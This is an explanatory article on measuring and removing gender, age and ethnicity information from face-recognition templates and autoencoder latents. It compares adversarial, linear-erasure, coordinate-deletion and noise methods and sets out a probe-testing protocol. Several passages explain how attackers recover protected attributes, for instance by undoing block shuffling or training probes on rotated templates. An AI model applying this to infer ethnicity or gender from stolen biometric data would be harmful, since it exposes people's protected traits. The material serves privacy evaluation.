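# Can an encoded face image be blind to gender, age or ethnicity? Measuring what the latent representation still reveals

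## What it would mean for an encoded face to be blind to an attribute

A face encoder is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, called a latent or embedding. The latent is then used in place of the photograph, for example to compare two faces or to redraw one with a change. An encoder is blind to an attribute such as gender, age or ethnicity if having its latents does not help anyone guess that attribute. Several research groups have built encoders that are meant to be blind, but it is hard to check whether they are, partly because it is unclear what "blind" should mean.

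Training a face recognition system pushes the latents of one person's photographs together and the latents of different people apart. The system stores a latent, called the template, for each person it enrols and compares it with the latent of a new photograph, usually by the angle between them. FaceNet, a widely used recognition network, outputs 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, another, outputs 512. An autoencoder instead pairs the encoder with a second network, the decoder, which reconstructs the photograph from the latent alone. The latent therefore has to hold the pose, the lighting and the haircut, which a recognition network should ideally ignore. However, *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023) reports that an attacker can also rebuild faces from recognition templates, even from some that designers had altered to hide attributes, depending on how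 complex the alteration was.

Recognition networks also encode much more than identity. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on templates from an ordinary ArcFace network, which had itself been trained without gender or ethnicity labels. On people who were not in the classifiers' training data, the best classifier for each attribute predicted gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy and a four-group ethnicity label with 90.0%.

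A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute from latents after the encoder has stopped changing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages classified correctly in each class, so guessing scores 50% with two classes and 25% with four, whatever the mix of people. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because 77% of the training images with an ethnicity label showed people in the Caucasian group, so a program that always answered "Caucasian" would have scored 77% on them.

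### Who wants blind latents

The usual reason for making an encoded face blind to an attribute is privacy. Whoever steals or buys a database of templates can infer things that the people in it never disclosed, such as ethnic origin, which is a specially protected category under European data protection law. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, call this function creep, meaning that data people provided only for recognition is used for another purpose.

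Others hope that removing gender information will make decisions fairer. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, found that at a very strict threshold an ArcFace network accepted 82% of genuine male pairs but only 74% of genuine female pairs. They suspected that gender information in the latents contributes to such gaps. Their initial evidence was thin. They compared two networks, and the one whose latents made gender harder to predict had the smaller gap at three of four thresholds. They then reduced the gap by suppressing gender. When Öztürk and colleagues suppressed gender, false matches became nearly as common for women as for men, but the system also wrongly rejected more people of both sexes (7.8% of women and 4.5% of men).

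In autoencoders, blindness to an attribute is useful for editing. If the latent holds everything about a face except age, and the decoder receives the age separately, a user can change the age without changing the rest of the face. Any age information left in the latent would conflict with the new setting.

An encoded face that is blind to one attribute can still reveal others. In *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) designed latents to be blind to facial expression, but gender and ethnicity remained almost as easy to predict from them as before.

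### What ordinary templates contain

In the broadest survey, *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained one neural network to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace templates. They counted an attribute as easily predictable if balanced accuracy passed 90% on all the test images, and as predictable if it passed 90% only on the half where the network was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 met neither standard. From ArcFace templates of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, the network predicted the label "male" with 98.4% balanced accuracy and "young" with 83.6%. Hair colour, beards and glasses were easier to predict than the shape of the face or nose, which is odd because recognition networks are supposed to disregard features a person can easily change. The same group extended the work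 to a third network in *On Soft-Biometric Information Stored in Biometric Face Embeddings* (2021).

A probe's score is best read as a minimum for how much information the templates contain, because it depends heavily on the type of probe and also on the amount of training data. Dhar and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier that can only draw a flat boundary through the space of latents, and got 76.01% for gender from ArcFace. Öztürk and colleagues got 65.1% with logistic regression, while a neural network with four hidden layers reached 95.8% on the same templates. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of about 13,000 images, Terhörst and colleagues predicted the labels "Asian", "White" and "Black" from ArcFace templates with 63% to 74% balanced accuracy, and they expected more data to raise the figures. The 90.0% for ethnicity, from probes that could draw on about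 three million training images, suggests they were right, though the labels differed.

Both of these larger studies used an identity-disjoint split, so nobody appears in both the training and test images. This matters because gender and ethnicity labels are normally assigned to each person, not each photograph, so a probe trained on someone's images can get the label right by recognising that person. On one set of altered templates, Öztürk and colleagues' neural network was right 88.7% of the time about people in its training data, but reached only 51.7% balanced accuracy on people who weren't in that data.

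Some studies report the AUROC instead of balanced accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case (a woman, say) above a random negative one (a man). Chance level is 0.5, and the value does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

Leakage figures also need a measure of usefulness beside them, because an encoder that outputs the same list for every face is blind to every attribute but useless. For recognition, the usual measure is the true match rate at a given false match rate. The threshold is set so that the system wrongly accepts, for instance, one in a thousand pairs of different people, and the true match rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts. The unaltered ArcFace templates scored 97.6% at that setting on IJB-C, a benchmark of 3,531 people. PFRNet, an earlier method for hiding attributes, brought gender prediction close to chance at its strongest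 setting, but its true match rate fell below 0.1%.

### Blindness as independence

Write X for the photograph, Z for its latent and C for the attribute. The encoder is blind to C when Z and C are statistically independent, that is, when

P(Z = z | C = c) is the same for every value c, whatever the latent z.

For latents made of continuous numbers, "Z = z" means that Z falls in a given region. The table describes two toy encoders whose latents consist of two numbers, each 0 or 1. It gives the share of each group's photographs that receives each latent.

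| Latent | Encoder A, women | Encoder A, men | Encoder B, women | Encoder B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0% |

Encoder A is blind to gender, meaning that its latents are statistically independent of gender. The latents still differ from face to face and might record glasses and a smile, but any rule for guessing gender from them will answer "woman" equally often for women and for men. A rule that answers "woman" 70% of the time is right for 70% of women and 30% of men, which averages to 50%. The average is the same for every other rule, so no classifier can beat chance, however complex it is or however much data it was trained on. Independence is also the only case in which the mutual information between latent and attribute is zero.

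Encoder B fully reveals gender, since its numbers are equal for a woman and unequal for a man, but it would still pass some common tests for blindness.

A classifier that looks only at the first number scores 50% on encoder B. That one classifier fails is a very weak claim, though people can base much stronger-sounding claims on it. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) reports that designers of privacy methods usually claim that nobody can infer the sensitive attributes from the treated templates. An experiment supports that claim only for the classifiers it tested.

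A stronger claim is that every fitted linear classifier fails. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the latent by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Under encoder B, the average latent is (0.5, 0.5) for both women and men. Given equal numbers of each, logistic regression therefore sets the weights to zero and gives everyone even odds. The claim is limited to fitted classifiers because a boundary drawn by hand to cut off the corner (1, 1) would classify half the women and all the men correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.

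In real templates too, a neural network can recover an attribute that a linear classifier cannot. LEACE, a method that erases an attribute for linear classifiers, lowered the gender classification score of Öztürk and colleagues' logistic regression from 65.1% to 48.0%. Their neural network still scored 96.0% on the erased templates, about the same as before.

Secret keys offer a different kind of protection, meant to make every classifier fail unless the attacker has the key. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), a study of attacks on protected face images and templates, recommends keys as one defence and mentions rotating the latent as a way to use them. But anyone with the key can still recover the attribute, including a thief who steals it along with the database. If the whole database uses one secret rotation, an attacker who knows the gender of some of the people in it can train a probe on the rotated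 templates without the key, because applying the same rotation to every latent leaves the groups as separable as they were.

PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of numbers within each template, also relies on hiding the order of the blocks. With blocks of 32 numbers or more, Öztürk and colleagues recovered the order using a model of ordinary templates, and leakage rose to within 11 percentage points of its level without protection. *Privacy Evaluation Protocols* (2020) recommends that testers follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume an attacker who knows exactly how the protection works. A blind latent would not reveal the attribute even to this attacker, whether or not the attacker had the keys.

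### Which population, and whose labels

Whether an encoding is independent of an attribute depends on both the encoder and the population of photographs. An encoder that outputs 1 if the face wears lipstick and 0 otherwise would provide strong evidence about gender in CelebA, where Terhörst and colleagues found that the large majority of male faces wear none. On photographs of newborns, the same encoder would always output 0, so its output would be independent of gender.

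An encoding that is independent of gender stays independent if only the proportion of women changes, because the definition depends only on the distribution within each group. It may not if the population contains different women, or different pictures of them. Öztürk and colleagues train on a stream that draws some people's photographs more often than others', and they concede that even exact independence in that stream would not guarantee independence on the test data.

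Blindness depends just as much on how the attribute is labelled. A latent that is blind to a fine set of categories is also blind to any coarser set made by merging them, but one that is blind to the coarser set may not be blind to the finer one. For example, a latent blind to "young" versus "not young" might still separate toddlers from students, as long as the latents typical of each group turned up as often among older people as among young people.

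Common face datasets use coarse labels, and many of the labels record what somebody saw in a picture. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels from human annotators, including "male" and "young". Another is "attractive", which shows how subjective the labelling can be. For FairFace, crowd workers judged each face's gender, age band and race, choosing from seven race groups. RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) sorts people into four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

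LFW's attribute labels are scores from an automatic classifier, not human judgements. Terhörst and colleagues checked them by eye, moving the cut-offs for each attribute until at least nine of the ten images nearest the cut-off looked correct, and had to discard 51.7% of the labels. Öztürk and colleagues took gender from the datasets' own records but annotated ethnicity themselves for two datasets of public figures. They counted people they had marked as Hispanic, Latin American or Middle Eastern as Caucasian because RFW's four groups had no category for them.

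Scores on different label sets are hard to compare for this reason. On FairFace, *FaceLinkGen* reports 94.29% accuracy for gender, 71.28% accuracy for the seven race groups, and an average error of 4.40 years for age. It probably adjusted the recognition network along with the probe, so these figures measure what a photograph contains more than what a fixed template contains.

Labels for gender, age and ethnicity can describe how a person looks to strangers or how public records list them. That is a reasonable target if the concern is software that sorts people by appearance. The labels don't establish a person's gender identity, ancestry or self-described ethnicity, and an age guessed from a picture may differ from the person's actual age. A latent representation could be blind to the label "Asian" as annotators apply it and still separate people of Korean descent from people of Vietnamese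 descent.

Random labeling errors do little harm to the definition of blindness. Suppose annotators get a two-way label wrong at random, at rates that depend only on the true value, but still do better than chance. Then a latent that is exactly independent of their labels is also exactly independent of the true ones. Random errors do more harm to measurement, because they lower a probe's score and make the leakage look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on the image are worse. If annotators tend to label short-haired women as men, a probe can score well by detecting short hair, and its score then partly measures the annotators' habits.

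## How encoders are made to hide an attribute

Independence from the attribute is a property of the whole distribution of latents, but a designer has only samples from it. Every method therefore replaces independence with a quantity that a program can compute from labelled photographs, such as one classifier's error or the gap between two averages. The choice of quantity affects what information about the attribute may remain in the latent.

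Some methods train the whole encoder from photographs. Most methods for face recognition leave the recognition network unchanged and learn a transform of its templates. Öztürk and colleagues point out that retraining the network changes every template, so the operator would have to enrol everybody again. For methods that transform templates, we write e for the original template and z for the altered one.

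### Training against an adversary

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, built an autoencoder for the kind of editing described earlier. They trained three networks together:

- The encoder E passes a 256 × 256 photograph x through seven layers, each of which halves its width and height. The latent consists of 512 grids of 2 × 2, or 2,048 numbers.
- The decoder D receives the latent and the attribute c (0 or 1) and redraws the photograph. It receives c afresh at every layer.
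- The discriminator is the training adversary, a classifier that receives only the latent and learns to predict c.

Without the adversary, the encoder and decoder would learn only to make D(E(x), c) match x. The latent can store wrinkles and grey hair, so the decoder can redraw them without c. Lample and colleagues report that the decoder then learns to ignore c, and switching c from "old" to "young" has no effect on the picture. If the latent held no information about age, the decoder would need c to redraw the wrinkles correctly.

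One way to force this would be to take two pictures that differ only in the attribute and require the same latent for both. The training set has no such pairs. Lample and colleagues instead ask for blindness in the exact sense defined earlier, and they use the adversary to push the encoder towards it. For each photograph, the encoder and decoder minimise

‖D(E(x), c) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − c | E(x)).

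The first term is the squared difference between the redrawn and original pixels. In the second, P(1 − c | E(x)) is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong label. −log P is 4.6 when the adversary gives the wrong label 1%, and falls to 0.69 when it gives both labels 50%. Meanwhile, the adversary is trained on the opposite objective, minimising −log P(c | E(x)).

The penalty drops further, to 0.01, if the adversary assigns a probability of 99% to the wrong label. An encoder can therefore lower this penalty by making the adversary confidently wrong, for instance by giving women the kind of latents that men had a moment earlier, until the adversary catches up. If the adversary were always the best possible classifier for the current latents, the second term would reach its minimum only when latent and attribute were independent. Finding that classifier anew at every step would take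 far too long, so Lample and colleagues alternate small updates to the adversary with small updates to the other two networks. The training therefore enforces only that one network, of one size and with one training history, fails to predict the attribute.

When the editor handles several attributes, the adversary predicts each one separately. Even with a perfect adversary of this kind, the latent could reveal whether two attributes agree, as long as it reveals neither one alone.

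The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too large, the latent holds little information about the photograph and the decoded images are blurry; if it is too small, the decoder ignores c again. Lample and colleagues start with λ at 0, so that the networks begin as an ordinary autoencoder, and raise it linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. They call this schedule critical because without it the adversary's term disturbed the encoder too much, even when λ was low. A likely reason is that, before the encoder has learned to represent faces, the easiest way to keep the adversary from predicting the attribute is to encode nothing about the face.

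The same design can hide ethnicity. Teru and Chakraborty (2019), in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification*, trained a Fader-style encoder on UTKFace, a face dataset with five ethnicity labels, hoping that a gender classifier using its latents would be less racially biased. But each face then has four wrong labels, and it matters how the adversary spreads its probability over them.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) uses a three-class example to show the problem with training an encoder only to lower the probability an adversary gives the true class. If the first class is the true one, the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) are equally good by that measure. Yet the first output is more informative, because it gives the third class a higher probability than the second. Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to maximise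 the entropy of the adversary's output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. The entropy is 1.01 for the uneven output and 1.10, the maximum for three classes, for the even one. With this change, training the encoder no longer requires attribute labels, although training the adversary still does.

Equal probabilities are the right target for the classifier's output only if the groups are equally common. If 77% of the training images show people in one group, the best classifier for a blind latent assigns that group a probability of 77% every time, and no encoder can make that classifier assign equal probabilities. Designers can avoid this problem by training on batches with equal numbers of images from each group.

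Two methods apply adversaries to the templates of a finished recognition network. Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, stack several linear layers on top of the template. They train the layers with a triplet loss, which pulls two photographs of one person together and pushes a photograph of somebody else away, and add the penalty

log(1 + |0.9 − P|),

where P is the probability that an attribute detector gives to one fixed class, say "male". The penalty vanishes when the detector answers "male, 90%" for every face, including women's. Morales and colleagues train the layers one at a time and retrain the detector along the way, so that a later layer can deal with information that an earlier one missed.

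*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), a study of automated recruitment, uses SensitiveNets to produce a face representation that it calls "blind" to gender and ethnicity. But apart from a rescaling to unit length, the whole stack of layers is equivalent to one linear map, which destroys information only in directions that it maps to zero. If the map only shrinks the direction that encodes gender, a classifier that rescales its inputs can undo the shrinking.

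In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues use a single linear layer with 256 outputs, followed by a simple nonlinearity that rescales negative values. An identity classifier keeps the result useful, and several small neural networks try to predict the attribute. The loss selects the predictor whose output is furthest from even odds and pushes that output towards them. They retrain only one predictor at a time, so that the others can still detect gender information in the places where the layer previously encoded it. If all the predictors were retrained together, they would all learn to detect the information in its current place, and the layer could shift it back to a place where none of them detected it any more.

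### Linear erasure

Linear erasers drop the running contest and aim at a condition that they can state exactly. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for representations of text, but it works on any list of numbers. A linear classifier for a two-valued attribute has a list of weights w, and it uses nothing about a template except its component along w. INLP removes that component:

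z = Pe, with P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

where I is the matrix that leaves every template unchanged. The old classifier now computes the same value for every face. A newly trained one can often find another direction that works, so INLP trains a second classifier on the projected templates, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always naming the largest group. The final transform is the product of all the projections, P = Pₘ ⋯ P₁P₀. Each round costs one dimension, and in word vectors Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

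*LEACE* (2023) hides the attribute from linear classifiers in one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant answer if all the groups have the same mean template. For any convex loss, which covers the usual training losses, replacing each template with its group's mean never increases a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are equal, the replacement makes all the templates identical, so the classifier can only give a constant answer. The paper also proves the converse, that if a constant answer is the best a linear classifier can do under every such loss, the group means must be equal.

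LEACE is the transform that equalises the means while changing the templates as little as possible:

z = e − M⁺QM(e − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the templates. The matrix M "whitens" the templates by rescaling and rotating them so that they vary equally in every direction. Q picks out the part of the whitened template that is correlated with the attribute, and M⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from the original template. For an attribute with two values, Q picks out one direction, so 511 of ArcFace's 512 dimensions remain.

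Four faces with two-number templates are enough to follow the calculation.

| Face | Original template | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Woman 2 | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Man 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Man 2 | (−1, −2) | (0, −1) |

The women's mean starts at (1, 1) and the men's at (−1, −1). For these points, the formula simplifies to subtracting (1, 1) from each woman's point and adding it to each man's. Both means are then (0, 0), and a linear classifier fitted to the new points can only give the same answer for every face. But the women's points are still twice as far from the centre as the men's. A rule that labels a face "woman" whenever its second number is above 1.5 or below −1.5 classifies all four faces correctly. LEACE makes the group means equal but puts no condition on how widely each group spreads, the shape of its distribution or how the numbers vary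 together.

The whitening keeps the change small. Moving each point to the nearest point on the line perpendicular to the diagonal would also equalise the means, but the average squared distance moved would be 3.25, compared with 2 for LEACE. INLP does worse here. The boundary with the widest gap between the sexes is the vertical line between them, so the first round deletes the first number. The means of the second number still differ (1 for women, −1 for men), so another round deletes that too, leaving every face at (0, 0).

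LEACE equalises the means of the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new images.

Newer erasers also try to hide the attribute from nonlinear classifiers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures dependence with kernels, functions that let a linear method detect curved relationships. Its optimisation problem has no closed-form solution, so it reshapes the representation gradually over many rounds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives the decoder the attribute separately, much like Fader Networks, and adds an explicit independence constraint. It shows that accurate reconstruction and independence together protect against nonlinear classifiers. This guarantee assumes independence, which training on a finite sample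 can only approximate.

### Discarding the coordinates that predict the attribute

A cruder approach is to delete the coordinates of the template that reveal the attribute. Incremental variable elimination (IVE), the method of *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019), trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the attribute. Each tree sorts templates by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single coordinate. A coordinate ranks higher if its tests are applied to many templates and separate the groups well. IVE deletes the top-ranked coordinates, trains a new ensemble on the rest, and repeats.

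IVE relies on the attribute being concentrated in a few coordinates, but there is little reason to expect this of a neural network's output. *Multi-IVE* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2023) therefore first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the templates in new, uncorrelated coordinates called components, ordered by how much the templates vary along them. It then deletes some of these components and converts the rest back into a template of the original length. A 512-number template that has lost 300 components still has 512 numbers, but it varies in only 212 directions.

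Multi-IVE can also target sex, age and ethnicity together. Melzi and colleagues tried three ways of combining them: deleting the top-ranked component for each attribute in turn, ranking components by how well they predict the combined category (such as "Asian woman under 30"), and ranking them by the sum of their three importance scores. Each version deletes three components per round for up to 170 rounds, which would leave two of the 512.

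IVE and Multi-IVE guarantee that certain coordinates are removed, and the designer decides when to stop removing them. Neither method imposes any condition on the coordinates that remain.

### Splitting the latent

*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, by Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, describes PFRNet, a network designed to separate identity information from attribute information. It encodes a 512-number template into an identity code of 496 numbers and an attribute code of 16, and a decoder rebuilds the template from both. After training, the system keeps only the identity code.

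Three losses are meant to keep gender out of the identity code and store it in the attribute code. The first is the reconstruction error. The second compares a batch of women with a batch of men. For each number in the identity code, it measures how far apart the two groups' average values and average squared values are, and training shrinks these differences. The third loss increases the same differences in the attribute code, to encourage the encoder to store gender there.

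If training succeeds completely, every number in the identity code has the same mean and variance for women as for men. That would rule out the LEACE result above, where the second number has an average square of 4 for women and 1 for men. It would still allow encoder B from the previous section, whose two numbers are equal for a woman and unequal for a man. Each number is 0 half the time and 1 half the time for both sexes, so its mean and variance match. PFRNet does not detect the difference because it compares the numbers one by one, not in combination. The third loss does not help, because gender can be present in both codes at once.

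TEMPER, the method of Öztürk and colleagues, combines a split latent with an adversary. After training, the operator uses only a linear map, which reduces the 512-number template to between 12 and 256 numbers, and a rescaling to unit length. The map is initialized to the leading principal components, which already distinguish people fairly well, so it doesn't have to learn to do this from scratch while training against the adversary.

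Each training step uses four photographs of each of 64 people, with equally many people from every group:

1. With the map held fixed, the adversary takes three steps towards predicting the attribute. It consists of a neural network and a linear classifier, and it practises both on the current templates and on a batch from its memory of the last 256.
2. With the adversary held fixed, the map takes one step towards maximising the entropy of the adversary's predictions, along with the other goals below.

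Like the staggered retraining in PASS, the memory is meant to stop the map from hiding the attribute in directions that the adversary has forgotten. Öztürk and colleagues also standardise the adversary's inputs. Otherwise the map could defeat the adversary by squeezing all the templates into a tiny region, where the groups would still differ but be hard to tell apart.

Giving everybody the same template would also satisfy the entropy goal, so a "relational" term keeps the similarity between two photographs of one person close to its original value. The map is one branch of a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its latents during training and limits how much information they carry. The other branch produces a 32-number code for the attribute, and a decoder rebuilds the original template from the outputs of both branches.

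Öztürk and colleagues prove that if the adversary always output the exact probability of each group, the entropy term would equal the mutual information between the template and the attribute, minus a constant. Minimising the term would then make the template less dependent on the attribute. A real adversary only approximates those probabilities, so they treat the term as a proxy for the mutual information.

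### Adding noise and releasing samples

Random noise can mask an attribute without removing it. Bortolato and colleagues describe cosine-sensitive noise as a perturbation designed to mask the attribute more than the identity. It needs no attribute labels. *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* classes both this noise and the shuffling of template blocks as transformations that leave the attribute information in place.

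Noise that averages zero and has the same distribution for everybody does not change the group means. How well it hides the attribute depends on how many coordinates differ between the groups. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men, and someone adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best guess of gender from that coordinate is right only 54% of the time. If all 512 coordinates differ this way, with separate noise on each, the best guess from their sum is right about 99% of the time.

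Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel*, let training decide what the randomness should cover. Their encoder outputs a probability distribution for each face, and the system releases a sample from it. In principle, training maximises

I(X; Z) − α I(C; Z),

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from seeing the other. The first term rewards latents that reveal a lot about the input, which can be a photograph or a template. The second penalises latents that reveal the attribute, and α sets how heavily.

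Nobody can compute either quantity directly for faces, so Razeghi and colleagues estimate them with neural networks. They show that the leakage is at most the total information in the latent plus the error of a decoder that receives both the latent and the attribute. Minimising this limit would have the same effect as in Fader Networks, since the latent need not contain information that the decoder already receives. However, the version they tested estimates leakage from how well a learned predictor guesses the attribute. If the predictor is poor, the estimate is too low, and training can lower the estimate while the true leakage stays high.

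### What each method constrains

The middle column assumes that training or fitting has fully succeeded.

| Method | What it constrains | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Networks | One adversary, trained alongside the encoder, cannot predict the attribute | Any pattern that this adversary misses |
| Maximum-entropy adversary | The adversary gives even odds for every face | Any pattern that this adversary misses |
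| SensitiveNets | A retrained detector gives one fixed answer for every face | Directions that the linear layers shrink without flattening |
| PASS | The strongest of several small classifiers gives even odds | Patterns that none of these classifiers uses |
| INLP | No linear classifier beats naming the largest group, on the fitting data | Nonlinear patterns |
| LEACE | All groups have the same mean, on the fitting data | Spread, shape and correlations within each group |
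| IVE and Multi-IVE | The top-ranked coordinates or components are missing | Everything in the remaining ones |
| PFRNet | Each number has the same mean and variance in every group | Relations between numbers, and finer differences in shape |
| TEMPER | A two-part adversary gives even odds for current templates | Any pattern that both parts miss |
| Cosine-sensitive noise | Nothing about the groups | The original group differences, underneath the noise |
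| Deep Variational Privacy Funnel, as tested | A learned predictor finds little information about the attribute | Information that the predictor misses |

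## How to run a probe test on face latents

A probe test trains new classifiers on the finished latents and measures how well they predict the attribute for people who were not in their training data. New classifiers are needed because they may recover an attribute that the encoder's training adversary could not. The details vary a lot between studies and can change the conclusion. Öztürk and colleagues worked out an unusually complete protocol to compare TEMPER with ten earlier methods. It is a good model for gender and ethnicity, but it doesn't cover age, which needs different measures.

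### Encoding the faces and dividing the people

The tester first freezes the encoder, together with any transform that hides the attribute, and encodes a large set of labelled faces. If the encoder kept changing, the score would describe a version that nobody will use. The tester should also use the same kind of latents that the system stores. Recognition systems often average the latents of several photographs into one template, and averaging could make the attribute easier to predict by cancelling out differences between the photographs. Öztürk and colleagues therefore tested both averaged templates and the latents of single photographs.

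The tester then puts all of each person's photographs in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe cannot score well by recognising people. Öztürk and colleagues trained their probes on VGGFace2, which has about 3.1 million labelled photographs of 8,631 public figures. They tested gender on IJB-C and ethnicity on RFW. Famous people appear in more than one collection, so they removed 4 people from IJB-C and 552 from RFW whose names also appeared in VGGFace2. They took at most ten pictures per person from IJB-C, so that people with many video frames would not dominate the score. This left 33,584 pictures of 3,527 people in IJB-C and 38,676 pictures of 10,877 people in RFW.

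Testing a probe on a different collection from the one it was trained on is realistic if the attacker trains on public photographs and then attacks a stolen database. It can also make the score too low, since a probe trained on pictures more like the test pictures sometimes does better. A tester with only one collection can use cross-validation. To test Negative Face Recognition, a method that replaces each value in a template with a random wrong one, Terhörst and colleagues divided the people into five groups. They trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group.

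### Training the probes

Before training, the tester standardises each number in the latent by subtracting its mean over the training latents and dividing by its standard deviation. The tester uses the same means and standard deviations to standardise the test latents. As with the inputs to TEMPER's adversary, this stops an encoder from passing the test just by squeezing its latents together. A neural network trained on the raw numbers might learn almost nothing, even though an attacker could undo the squeezing with a multiplication.

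The tester also weights the training errors so that each class has the same total weight. VGGFace2 has about twelve times as many pictures of people in the Caucasian group as in the Asian group, so a mistake about an Asian face should count about twelve times as much as one about a Caucasian face. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which measured how much gender information leaks from the outputs of object-recognition models, instead trained and tested its classifiers on equal numbers of images of men and women. That is simpler, but it discards pictures of the larger group.

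Öztürk and colleagues trained a simpler neural network without these two steps, using raw templates and unweighted errors. On one set of tightly squeezed templates, it classified every picture as male and so scored 50.0%, while their standard network scored 70.4%. They also tested both networks on templates from IVE, the method that deletes coordinates, after it had deleted 480 of the 512. The simpler network classified 96.1% of the RFW pictures as Caucasian and scored 27.3%, against 40.4% for the standard network. The simpler network was also half as wide, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two steps. But a tester who relied on it would have declared both sets of templates nearly blind.

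The protocol uses four kinds of probe:

| Probe | How it classifies a latent | Training latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up the numbers with fitted weights | About 3.1 million |
| Multilayer perceptron | Passes the numbers through a neural network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units | About 3.1 million |
| Nearest neighbours | Takes a vote among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar training latents | 1 million |
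| Kernel support vector machine | Takes a weighted vote among selected training latents, in which closer ones count more | 86,000 |

A nearest-neighbours probe has no training errors to weight, so it needs a different correction for unequal groups. If most of the stored latents belong to Caucasian people, most neighbours will too. Öztürk and colleagues therefore also counted the votes with each group's total divided by its share of the training data. On one 42-number template, this raised the ethnicity score with 51 neighbours from 26.6% to 37.6%.

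The tester reports the balanced accuracy of the best probe. An average would be misleading, because an attacker can use whichever probe works. The best probe is also hard to predict. Across 196 settings of the earlier methods, the multilayer perceptron was best on 127 and the support vector machine on 46. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four probes, was best on 14 of the 41 TEMPER encoders trained with heavier privacy penalties. Even the best score is only a lower bound on the true leakage, as Wang and colleagues also point out.

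Öztürk and colleagues call leakage "near chance" if the best probe scores at most 52.5% for gender or 27.5% for ethnicity. These cut-offs suit their test sets and would be wrong for much smaller ones.

### Testing for age

Age is a number, so the natural probe is a regressor that estimates it in years. The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and labelled ages. This score means little until the tester compares it with the error from guessing the same age for everybody. The best constant guess is the median age, because moving the guess in either direction takes it further from at least half the people.

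If the ages in the test set run evenly from 20 to 60, always guessing the median, 40, gives an average error of 10 years, so a probe with an error of 5 years has learned a lot. But if they run evenly from 20 to 30, always guessing 25 gives an error of only 2.5 years, and an error of 5 years is no evidence that the probe has learned anything. The median should come from the test labels, because when the test people are older than the training people, the training median is too low and a probe could beat it merely by guessing higher.

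*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of what language models encode about geography, turns this kind of comparison into a single number:

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error).

The control error there is the average error, over ten runs, of probes trained on randomly shuffled targets. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the control scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For age, the tester can replace the control error with the error from always guessing the median age.

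Regression can miss leakage entirely. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of people aged 20, 35, 50 and 65, and the latent shows only whether a person is in the middle two age groups or the outer two. For someone in the outer groups, any guess from 20 to 65 gives the lowest possible expected error, 22.5 years. For someone in the middle groups, any guess from 35 to 50 gives the lowest possible expected error, 7.5 years. A regressor using the latent therefore can't do better than guessing 42.5 for everyone, which gives an average error of 15 years.

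A probe for a young/old label misses this leakage too. If "young" means under 40, each pair contains equal numbers of young and old people, so the probe scores 50%, which is chance. But a probe that chooses among the four ages can score 50% where chance is 25%. A young/old label also makes age look harder to predict than it is, because many people are close to the cut-off, where annotators disagree and a small error in estimated age changes the label.

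Accuracy over several age bands is therefore worth reporting alongside regression error, though it depends heavily on the bands chosen. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) used four bands on each of two datasets. On CelebSet, a set of celebrity photographs, the bands were 3–22, 23–40, 41–59 and 60–76. On the Chicago Face Database they were 17–24, 25–27, 28–32 and 33–56, based on how old the people looked to raters. An estimate three years off will usually fall in the right band on CelebSet but often in the wrong one on the Chicago Face Database.

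### What to compare a score with

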